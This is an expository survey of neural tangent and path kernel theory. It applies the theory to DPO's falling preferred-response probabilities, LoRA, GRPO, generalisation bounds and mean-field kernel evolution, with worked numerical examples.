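Several groups have observed that during DPO the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one. The evolution equation gives an exact condition for a small step on one pair. Let v₊ and v₋ be the parameter gradients of log π(y₊) and log π(y₋). The step moves the parameters in the direction v₊ − v₋, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

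|v₊|² − v₊ · v₋ for the preferred response, and v₊ · v₋ − |v₋|² for the rejected one.

The difference between the two changes is |v₊ − v₋|², which is never negative, so the loss falls. But both responses can become less likely. If |v₊|² = 1, |v₋|² = 4 and v₊ · v₋ = 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.5 and that of the rejected response by 2.5. The preferred response can become less likely only if the two gradients have a positive inner product and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Unlikely tokens have a large p − e_y, so an unlikely rejected response tends to have a long gradient.

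Ren and Sutherland add an account of where the lost probability goes, which they call the squeezing effect. They analyse a model with fixed features that trains only its output layer. Pushing down one token with a step of size 1 changes the logits by p − e_y, so every other token's logit rises by its own probability. The likeliest token gains most, as in this example, where training pushes down token D:

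| Token | Peaked start | After the step | Even start | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.25 | 0.297 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.25 | 0.297 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.25 | 0.297 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.109 |

When the starting distribution is peaked, B and C lose almost half their probability, although training didn't push on them directly. Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the token being pushed down always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. In ordinary DPO, the responses usually come from people or other models, so both responses in a pair may be unlikely under the model being trained and lose probability as B and C do.

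The squeezing effect disappears if the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text. The two p terms in the loss factors then cancel, so in this simple model only the logits of those two tokens change. Squeezing therefore occurs only after the responses have diverged, a complication that Ren and Sutherland leave for later work.

Other researchers explain the fall differently. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to curvature, because a negative gradient makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which uses the same three factors for models that also take images, attributes the fall to rejected responses that are too easy, because the factor 1 − σ(m) often suppresses their gradients too little. *Reinforcement Learning for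 Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives an argument without kernels, citing earlier work showing that the expected drop in log-probability is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so cannot be negative. That is true of responses sampled from the reference model, but preferred responses are a selected group or come from elsewhere, so the result does not make their decline inevitable.

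### Testing the account

Ren and Sutherland trained language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response fell more slowly than that of its rephrased versions, while the log-probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrased versions. One would expect this if DPO's upward push on the preferred response and downward push on the rejected one spread to similar responses through the kernel.

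To find where the missing probability went, they measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Because the most likely tokens were chosen again as the model changed, this rise shows that the predictions became more peaked, but not that any particular response became more likely. Longer supervised training before DPO also made the decline steeper, in line with the prediction that squeezing is worse when the model's predictions are already peaked.

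A more direct test changed the cause. Ren and Sutherland first trained a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then fell more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less. Two language models acted as judges and compared the results with those of the usual procedure:

| Passes of DPO | Preferred by ChatGPT | Preferred by Claude |
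|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new procedure was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, as predicted. It also exposed the model to more responses in the first stage, so weaker squeezing may not explain the whole improvement.

The three-factor formula needs only a small training step, but using it to explain a whole run also requires some stability in the kernel. Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's influence on others keeps roughly the same proportions, which is weaker than assuming a fixed kernel. They checked this directly only for a small network on handwritten digits. The kernel's magnitude changed a lot during training, but the order of the similarities between digits was fairly stable.

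Calculating the kernel for language models required too much compute, so the paper tracked a lower bound on its size. It divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors to get this bound. The bound was fairly stable, but the kernel itself could still have changed. The bound is also calculated from the same changes in probability that the kernel is meant to explain, so it is not independent evidence.

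### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by keeping each weight matrix W fixed and training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 768 by 768 matrix and rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to explain why LoRA can work with so few trainable parameters. In LoRA's update BA to a weight matrix W, B starts with random entries and A starts at zero. If M is the gradient of the output with respect to W, then at initialization the gradient with respect to A is BᵀM and the gradient with respect to B is zero. The kernel is therefore made of inner products between random projections of the original gradients, and these projections roughly preserve inner products if the rank is large enough. At rank 8 the approximation is crude for any one matrix. If M has rank one, for example, its projected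 squared length typically varies by about 50%. Errors from different matrices partly cancel, and in experiments at this rank LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning on several tasks.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) reviews a proof that, in lazy training on N examples, full fine-tuning has a solution of rank at most about √N. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) gives a more exact bound, the largest r for which r(r + 1)/2 is at most N times the number of outputs. With one output, this is 7 for 32 examples and 140 for 10,000. For large datasets, the theorem therefore does not cover the commonly used ranks of 8 or 16, though they may still work.

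Training may not find a solution even if one exists. The output depends on the product BA, so it is not linear in the trained parameters B and A even if it is linear in W. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* also cites a 2025 proof that, outside lazy training, LoRA converges either to a low-rank global minimum or to a quite different high-rank solution.

The initial kernel can still help in choosing which layers to fine-tune. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) used the kernel's eigenvalues to select layers 0 and 7 for a grammar task, and layers 0, 5 and 11 for SST-2. These choices gave the lowest loss after fine-tuning, and computing the kernel took much less time than training for ten epochs.

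### Reinforcement learning

Many recent reasoning models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the others. Without the method's extra safeguards, one small update changes the log-probability of any answer τ by about

η Σ_i r_i ∇log π(τ) · ∇log π(τ_i),

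where τ_i is a sampled answer and r_i its relative score, up to a constant factor. The inner product is a tangent kernel on log-probabilities, and the score takes the place of the loss derivative. *Behavior Injection* (2025) analyses GRPO with a closely related quantity, which it calls data co-influence.

The description becomes harder to use over many updates because the model itself generates the answers τ_i. A kernel machine sums over a fixed set of training examples, but here each update changes which examples come next. Even a constant kernel would not give the closed-form solution available for the squared loss. Ren and Sutherland say their analysis does not directly apply to such methods unless the training text is fixed in advance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the three factors to individual tokens under GRPO, but notes that fresh samples make it harder to track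 the model with a fixed set of test responses.

Some analyses of reinforcement learning assume a stable kernel on thin evidence. *TraPO* (2025) relies on results for very wide networks, and also assumes that the gradients of correct and incorrect answers are nearly perpendicular. Ren and Sutherland's experiments give some reason to doubt the second assumption, because supervised training on preferred responses at first made rejected responses more probable too. However, a rejected response is not necessarily incorrect. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) supports its assumption of stable gradients by citing Malladi and colleagues, who studied classification from small training sets with a much smaller model and found several tasks where fine-tuning was not lazy.

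A kernel theory is possible even when the data and targets change during training. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) derive a closed-form solution for temporal-difference learning, where a network predicts future rewards and its own predictions help set its targets. Their solution allows the batches and targets to change over time, but it assumes a network with far more parameters than it needs. They tested it on a deterministic grid world, not a language model.

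## Can a kernel taken from the training run explain generalisation?

A network generalises if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. An explanation of this could predict the result before training, account for it afterwards, or work out what would have happened with a different loss. The kernels discussed so far differ in which of these they can do:

| Kernel | Predicts the result before training? | Accounts for it afterwards? | Predicts the result of another loss? |
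|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, or tangent kernel at initialisation | Yes, if training is lazy | Yes, if training is lazy | Yes, if training is lazy under both losses |
| After kernel | No | In special cases, such as silent alignment | No |
| Path kernel | No | Yes, if the training steps are small | No |

If the kernel changes during training, the final kernel depends on the loss used. In the network f(x) = a (w · x), for example, one cannot infer the final kernel under the logistic loss from the final kernel under the squared loss.

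An exact description of a finished training run may not explain generalisation. The path kernel formula holds both for a network trained on correct labels and for one trained on random labels, though the second does no better than chance on new data, even when it fits its training data. An explanation has to identify what differs between the two networks' kernels or weights.

### Do networks discover representations?

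Domingos's theorem leads him to doubt that deep learning discovers representations. According to the theorem, a trained network predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, and the features used in the comparison are gradients of a function chosen before training. He argues that, because these features are predefined, gradient descent only selects among them for use in the kernel.

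The argument fails because the features are not fully predefined. The architecture fixes the gradient ∇f(x; θ) as a function of the input and the parameters, but the path kernel evaluates this gradient at the parameters visited during training, which depend on the data and the loss.

The tangent kernel's features include the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the output weights. So if those activations are a learned representation, the kernel contains that representation. For example, suppose training turns w from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the network f(x) = v · max(0, w · x). The activation for the input (0, 1) then rises from 0 to 1, and so does the derivative of f with respect to v, which is one of the kernel's features.

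Gradient descent can be said to have discovered this feature even though it selected it from those the architecture allows. Every representation a network can have corresponds to some setting of its parameters, and all of those settings are available before training. If selecting among them did not count as discovery, no learning method with a fixed architecture could discover a representation.

The limits of fixed kernels do not apply to path kernels either. A path kernel formula also holds for the small network that found the one relevant coordinate from far fewer examples than any fixed kernel needs, because that network was trained by gradient flow.

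Domingos also describes a network's weights as a superposition of the training examples, and kernel machines as methods that memorise data. But the examples cannot be recovered from their weighted sum alone. For instance, a linear predictor with weights (1, −2) could be the sum 7 · (1, 0) − 2 · (3, 1) of the training inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), but many other training sets would have produced the same weights.

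In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) repeat the claim that gradient descent selects features from a space fixed by the architecture. Their main contribution is to extend the path kernel formula to stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The extended formula requires smooth activation functions and gives the network's expected output over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. In their experiments, the kernel's similarities came to follow the classes during training, which is better evidence for learned representations than against them.

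Guo and colleagues link generalisation to the kernel's null space, the functions with eigenvalue zero. They show that the error remaining after convergence is concentrated near this space. For example, a model with the kernel x_(1) x′_(1) can't learn the x_(2) term in the target x_(1) + x_(2), however many examples it has. The result identifies what a model with a given kernel failed to learn, but it doesn't explain why training produced that kernel.

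### Proving things about an unknown kernel

The best defence of the kernel view is that one can prove useful results about a kernel without knowing its values in advance. Weight decay provides a short example. Suppose that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^k, as in ReLU networks without biases, and that training with the penalty (λ/2)|θ|² has reached a point where the parameters no longer move. The penalty then balances the loss, so

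θ = −(1/λ) Σ_i g_i ∇f(x_i),

where g_i is the loss derivative at x_i. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives θ · ∇f(x) = k f(x), and therefore

f(x) = −(1/(kλ)) Σ_i g_i Θ_T(x, x_i).

The weights −g_i/(kλ) do not depend on x, so the network is strictly a kernel machine, and its kernel is the after kernel. This holds at any width and for any differentiable loss. For example, training f(x) = u · w · x with the squared loss on x = 1 with label 4 and λ = 1 can end at u = w = √3. The after kernel is then 6xx′, the loss derivative is −1 and k is 2, so the formula gives 3x, which is the network's output.

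The formula accounts for the predictor after training. Drawing conclusions about new data requires either a bound on how much this kind of predictor can overfit or a way to calculate the kernel before training.

### The loss path kernel

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, apply the path kernel idea to the loss instead of the output. Let z be an input together with its label, and ℓ_t(z) the network's loss on it at time t. The loss path kernel is

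K_T(z, z′) = ∫ ∇ℓ_t(z) · ∇ℓ_t(z′) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to T. By the chain rule, the inner product equals the tangent kernel Θ_t(x, x′) multiplied by the loss derivatives at both examples.

Because it includes both derivatives, the loss path kernel is symmetric, unlike Domingos's loss-weighted version. It is also positive semi-definite, because for any numbers c_i

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K_T(z_i, z_j) = ∫ |Σ_i c_i ∇ℓ_t(z_i)|² dt ≥ 0.

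If gradient flow minimises the average loss over n examples, the loss on any example z changes at the rate −(1/n) Σ_i ∇ℓ_t(z) · ∇ℓ_t(z_i). Adding up the changes gives

ℓ_T(z) = ℓ_0(z) − (1/n) Σ_i K_T(z, z_i).

Every training example has the same weight, −1/n, whatever the loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues call the result a general kernel machine because the initial loss ℓ_0(z) varies with z.

Take the model f(x) = w · x with a single number as input, and train it from w = 0 with the squared loss on x = 1 with label 1, until it fits:

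| Example | Loss before training | Loss path kernel with the training example | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, label 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x = 1, label 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 2, label 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same input but opposite similarities, because the kernel compares labelled examples. It therefore gives the loss on an example whose label is known, but can't make a prediction for a new input without a label. This matters less when studying generalisation, where the aim is to explain the loss on new labelled data.

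### What the bounds guarantee

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average training loss. One standard way to bound it uses Rademacher complexity, R, which measures how well the losses of some function in a class can match random signs on the training set. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Chen, Huang and colleagues apply this to the functions that gradient flow could produce from different training sets, with a limit on the size of their kernels. This class is much smaller than the set of all functions the architecture can represent. One of their two bounds on R depends on the kernel's trace (the sum of each example's similarity with itself) and on how much the kernel varies between training sets. The other depends on how much the final losses vary.

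They tested the bounds on a network with 100 hidden neurons, trained with the logistic loss to separate 1,000 images of the digits 1 and 7. By training on up to 100 other samples, they estimated R at 0.03. A statistical extrapolation to the worst possible sample gave 0.06. Two older approaches gave values of about 141 and 56,000, even without their constant factors, which are too large to constrain a loss that cannot exceed 1.

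The figure of 0.03 is only part of the bound. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the other term in the inequality adds 0.13, so the bound on the gap is about 0.19, or 0.25 with the extrapolated value. The guarantee also requires a loss of at most 1, but the logistic loss can exceed 1 on a misclassified example.

It is uncertain how much the kernel contributes to this result, because the value of 0.06 comes from the bound that compares the losses of networks trained on different samples, and those losses could be measured directly without a kernel. The estimate is also slow to compute. It took 500 seconds using 20 other samples, compared with 0.29 seconds to train the network.

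Replacing some of the labels with random ones raised both the bound and the true gap. Bounds based only on the architecture cannot show this increase, because they give the same value for real and random labels.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, remove the need for other training sets. They prove that replacing one of the n examples changes the trained parameters by an amount proportional to 1/n. Kernels from different training sets are therefore similar, and the one from the actual run is enough. The main term of their bound is

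Γ = (2/n) · √(L_0 − L_T) · √(Σ_i ∫ |∇ℓ_t(z_i)|² dt),

where L_t is the average training loss at time t. The first square root contains the total drop in this loss, and the second contains the kernel's trace. Suppose the loss falls from 0.7 to 0, and the squared gradient of a typical example integrates to 10 over the run. Γ is then 0.17 with 1,000 examples and 0.017 with 100,000. Networks that fit their data quickly, with small gradients, get a better bound. Random labels tend to keep the gradients large for longer, which raises Γ.

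The theorem assumes gradient flow, a loss between 0 and 1, and gradients that are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. It also adds an error term, which for neural networks is at most of order √(T/n), where T is the training time and n is the size of the dataset. This term shrinks as n grows if T stays fixed, but it may not shrink if T grows in proportion to n, and then the theorem may guarantee nothing.

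When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Γ followed the true gap closely, including when the network began to overfit. They suggest monitoring Γ to decide when to stop training, without using test data. The experiment is good evidence that Γ is a useful indicator, but it doesn't show that the guarantee applies, because Γ leaves out the error term and the guarantee requires smoothness that ResNet18's ReLU activations lack.

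They also use the bound to compare feature learning with fixed kernels. Suppose the target depends on only one direction in a d-dimensional input space, and is a polynomial of degree p whose lowest-order component has degree s. For a network with one hidden layer, trained in two stages with the squared loss, Γ becomes small with about d^(s/2 + 2) examples, while kernel methods need about d^p. With s = 2 and p = 6, this is d³ against d⁶, but with s = p = 2 the network's bound is worse, at d³ against d². A small Γ means only that the training and test losses are close, so both could still be high.

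None of these bounds predicts the effect of changing the loss. Each loss needs its own training run, and the resulting bounds are not directly comparable, because one limits the generalisation gap in squared loss and the other limits the gap in cross-entropy.

### Calculating the kernel's path in advance

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, calculate how the kernel changes during training without having to train the network. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that describes a large system through averages over its parts. In their infinite-width limit, the kernels change during training but do not depend on the random initial weights. The parameter γ_0 sets the strength of feature learning, and γ_0 = 0 gives the fixed NTK.

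The theory uses two kernels for each layer, one of activations and one of gradients, which compare inputs at two points in training. These kernels determine how the activations and gradients of a typical neuron are distributed, and averaging over that distribution gives the kernels again. The calculation starts from a guess and repeats these two steps until the kernels stop changing. The kernels from all layers are then combined to give the tangent kernel, which is used to calculate the network's outputs.

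The equations depend on the loss only through its derivatives with respect to the outputs, so they apply to any differentiable loss. Bordelon and Pehlevan use the squared loss in their main experiments.

A two-layer linear network shows how the theory can compare losses. Let the training inputs be whitened, so that their Gram matrix is the identity. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve this case for the squared loss. The tangent kernel on the training set starts with an eigenvalue of 2 in every direction. When the list of outputs has reached length F, the eigenvalue is 2q in the direction of the labels and 1 + q in all others, where

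q = √(1 + γ_0² F²).

With labels of 1 and −1, the logistic loss follows the same law, because it also pushes every output equally hard towards its label. The losses differ only in how far the outputs go. For four training examples, the ratio of the two eigenvalues is:

| γ_0 | Squared loss, outputs end at 1 or −1 | Logistic loss, once outputs reach 10 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
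| 1 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.99 |

The ratio approaches 2, as in silent alignment. At γ_0 = 0.1, the kernel's proportions barely change under the squared loss but change clearly under the logistic loss. With strong feature learning, the final proportions hardly depend on the loss. In this simple case, the theory predicts the result of training and the effect of changing the loss.

The predictions also hold for some nonlinear networks. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the predicted activation kernels of a four-layer network matched those of trained networks almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. Convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels learned in nearly the same way with the same γ_0.

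The calculation is difficult for larger datasets because computing time grows as P³T³, where P is the number of examples and T the number of time steps. Ten times as many examples therefore take a thousand times as long. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, a single kernel has 10¹² entries. The derivation is not fully rigorous, and it assumes that the dataset and training time stay fixed as the width grows.

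Later work describes the final predictor more explicitly. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) show that infinitely wide networks that learn features can still end up as kernel machines, with kernels that depend on the data. They derive these kernels for Bayesian networks and for gradient flow with weight decay, and report that they give lower test losses on benchmark datasets than kernels from lazy training. Montanari and Urbani (2025) used mean-field theory to study overfitting in two-layer networks. According to a summary by Chen, Wang and colleagues, they found that the network first learns features, then generalises steadily for a long period, and overfits only when the training time becomes comparable to the number of examples.

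### Recursive feature machines

Recursive feature machines, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, learn a kernel without training a network. They start with an ordinary kernel and fit it to the labels by kernel ridge regression. The next step takes the gradient of the fitted predictor with respect to the input, which shows the directions in which the prediction is most sensitive. Averaging over the training examples gives the matrix

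M = (1/n) Σ_i ∇_x f(x_i) ∇_x f(x_i)ᵀ.

The kernel then uses M to measure distances between inputs, so differences in sensitive directions count for more, and the procedure repeats. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that networks learn features in a similar way. They found that in trained networks, WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, closely matches the corresponding average of gradients.

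Finding one relevant coordinate among 1,000 shows why repetition helps. With a linear kernel, 100 examples, and only the diagonal entries of M, the first fit gives the relevant coordinate a weight of about 0.1 and each of the others a weight of about 0.01 in size. M contains the squares of these weights, so the next kernel emphasises the relevant coordinate about 100 times as much as a typical other one. The second fit raises its weight to about 0.8. This improvement is possible because the kernel depends on the labels through M.

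This makes it possible to predict a network's features without training the network, if the proposed similarity to networks holds for the task. The standard algorithm uses the squared loss. One could instead fit the predictor with the logistic loss and calculate M in the same way, but agreement with networks under one loss would not guarantee agreement under the other.
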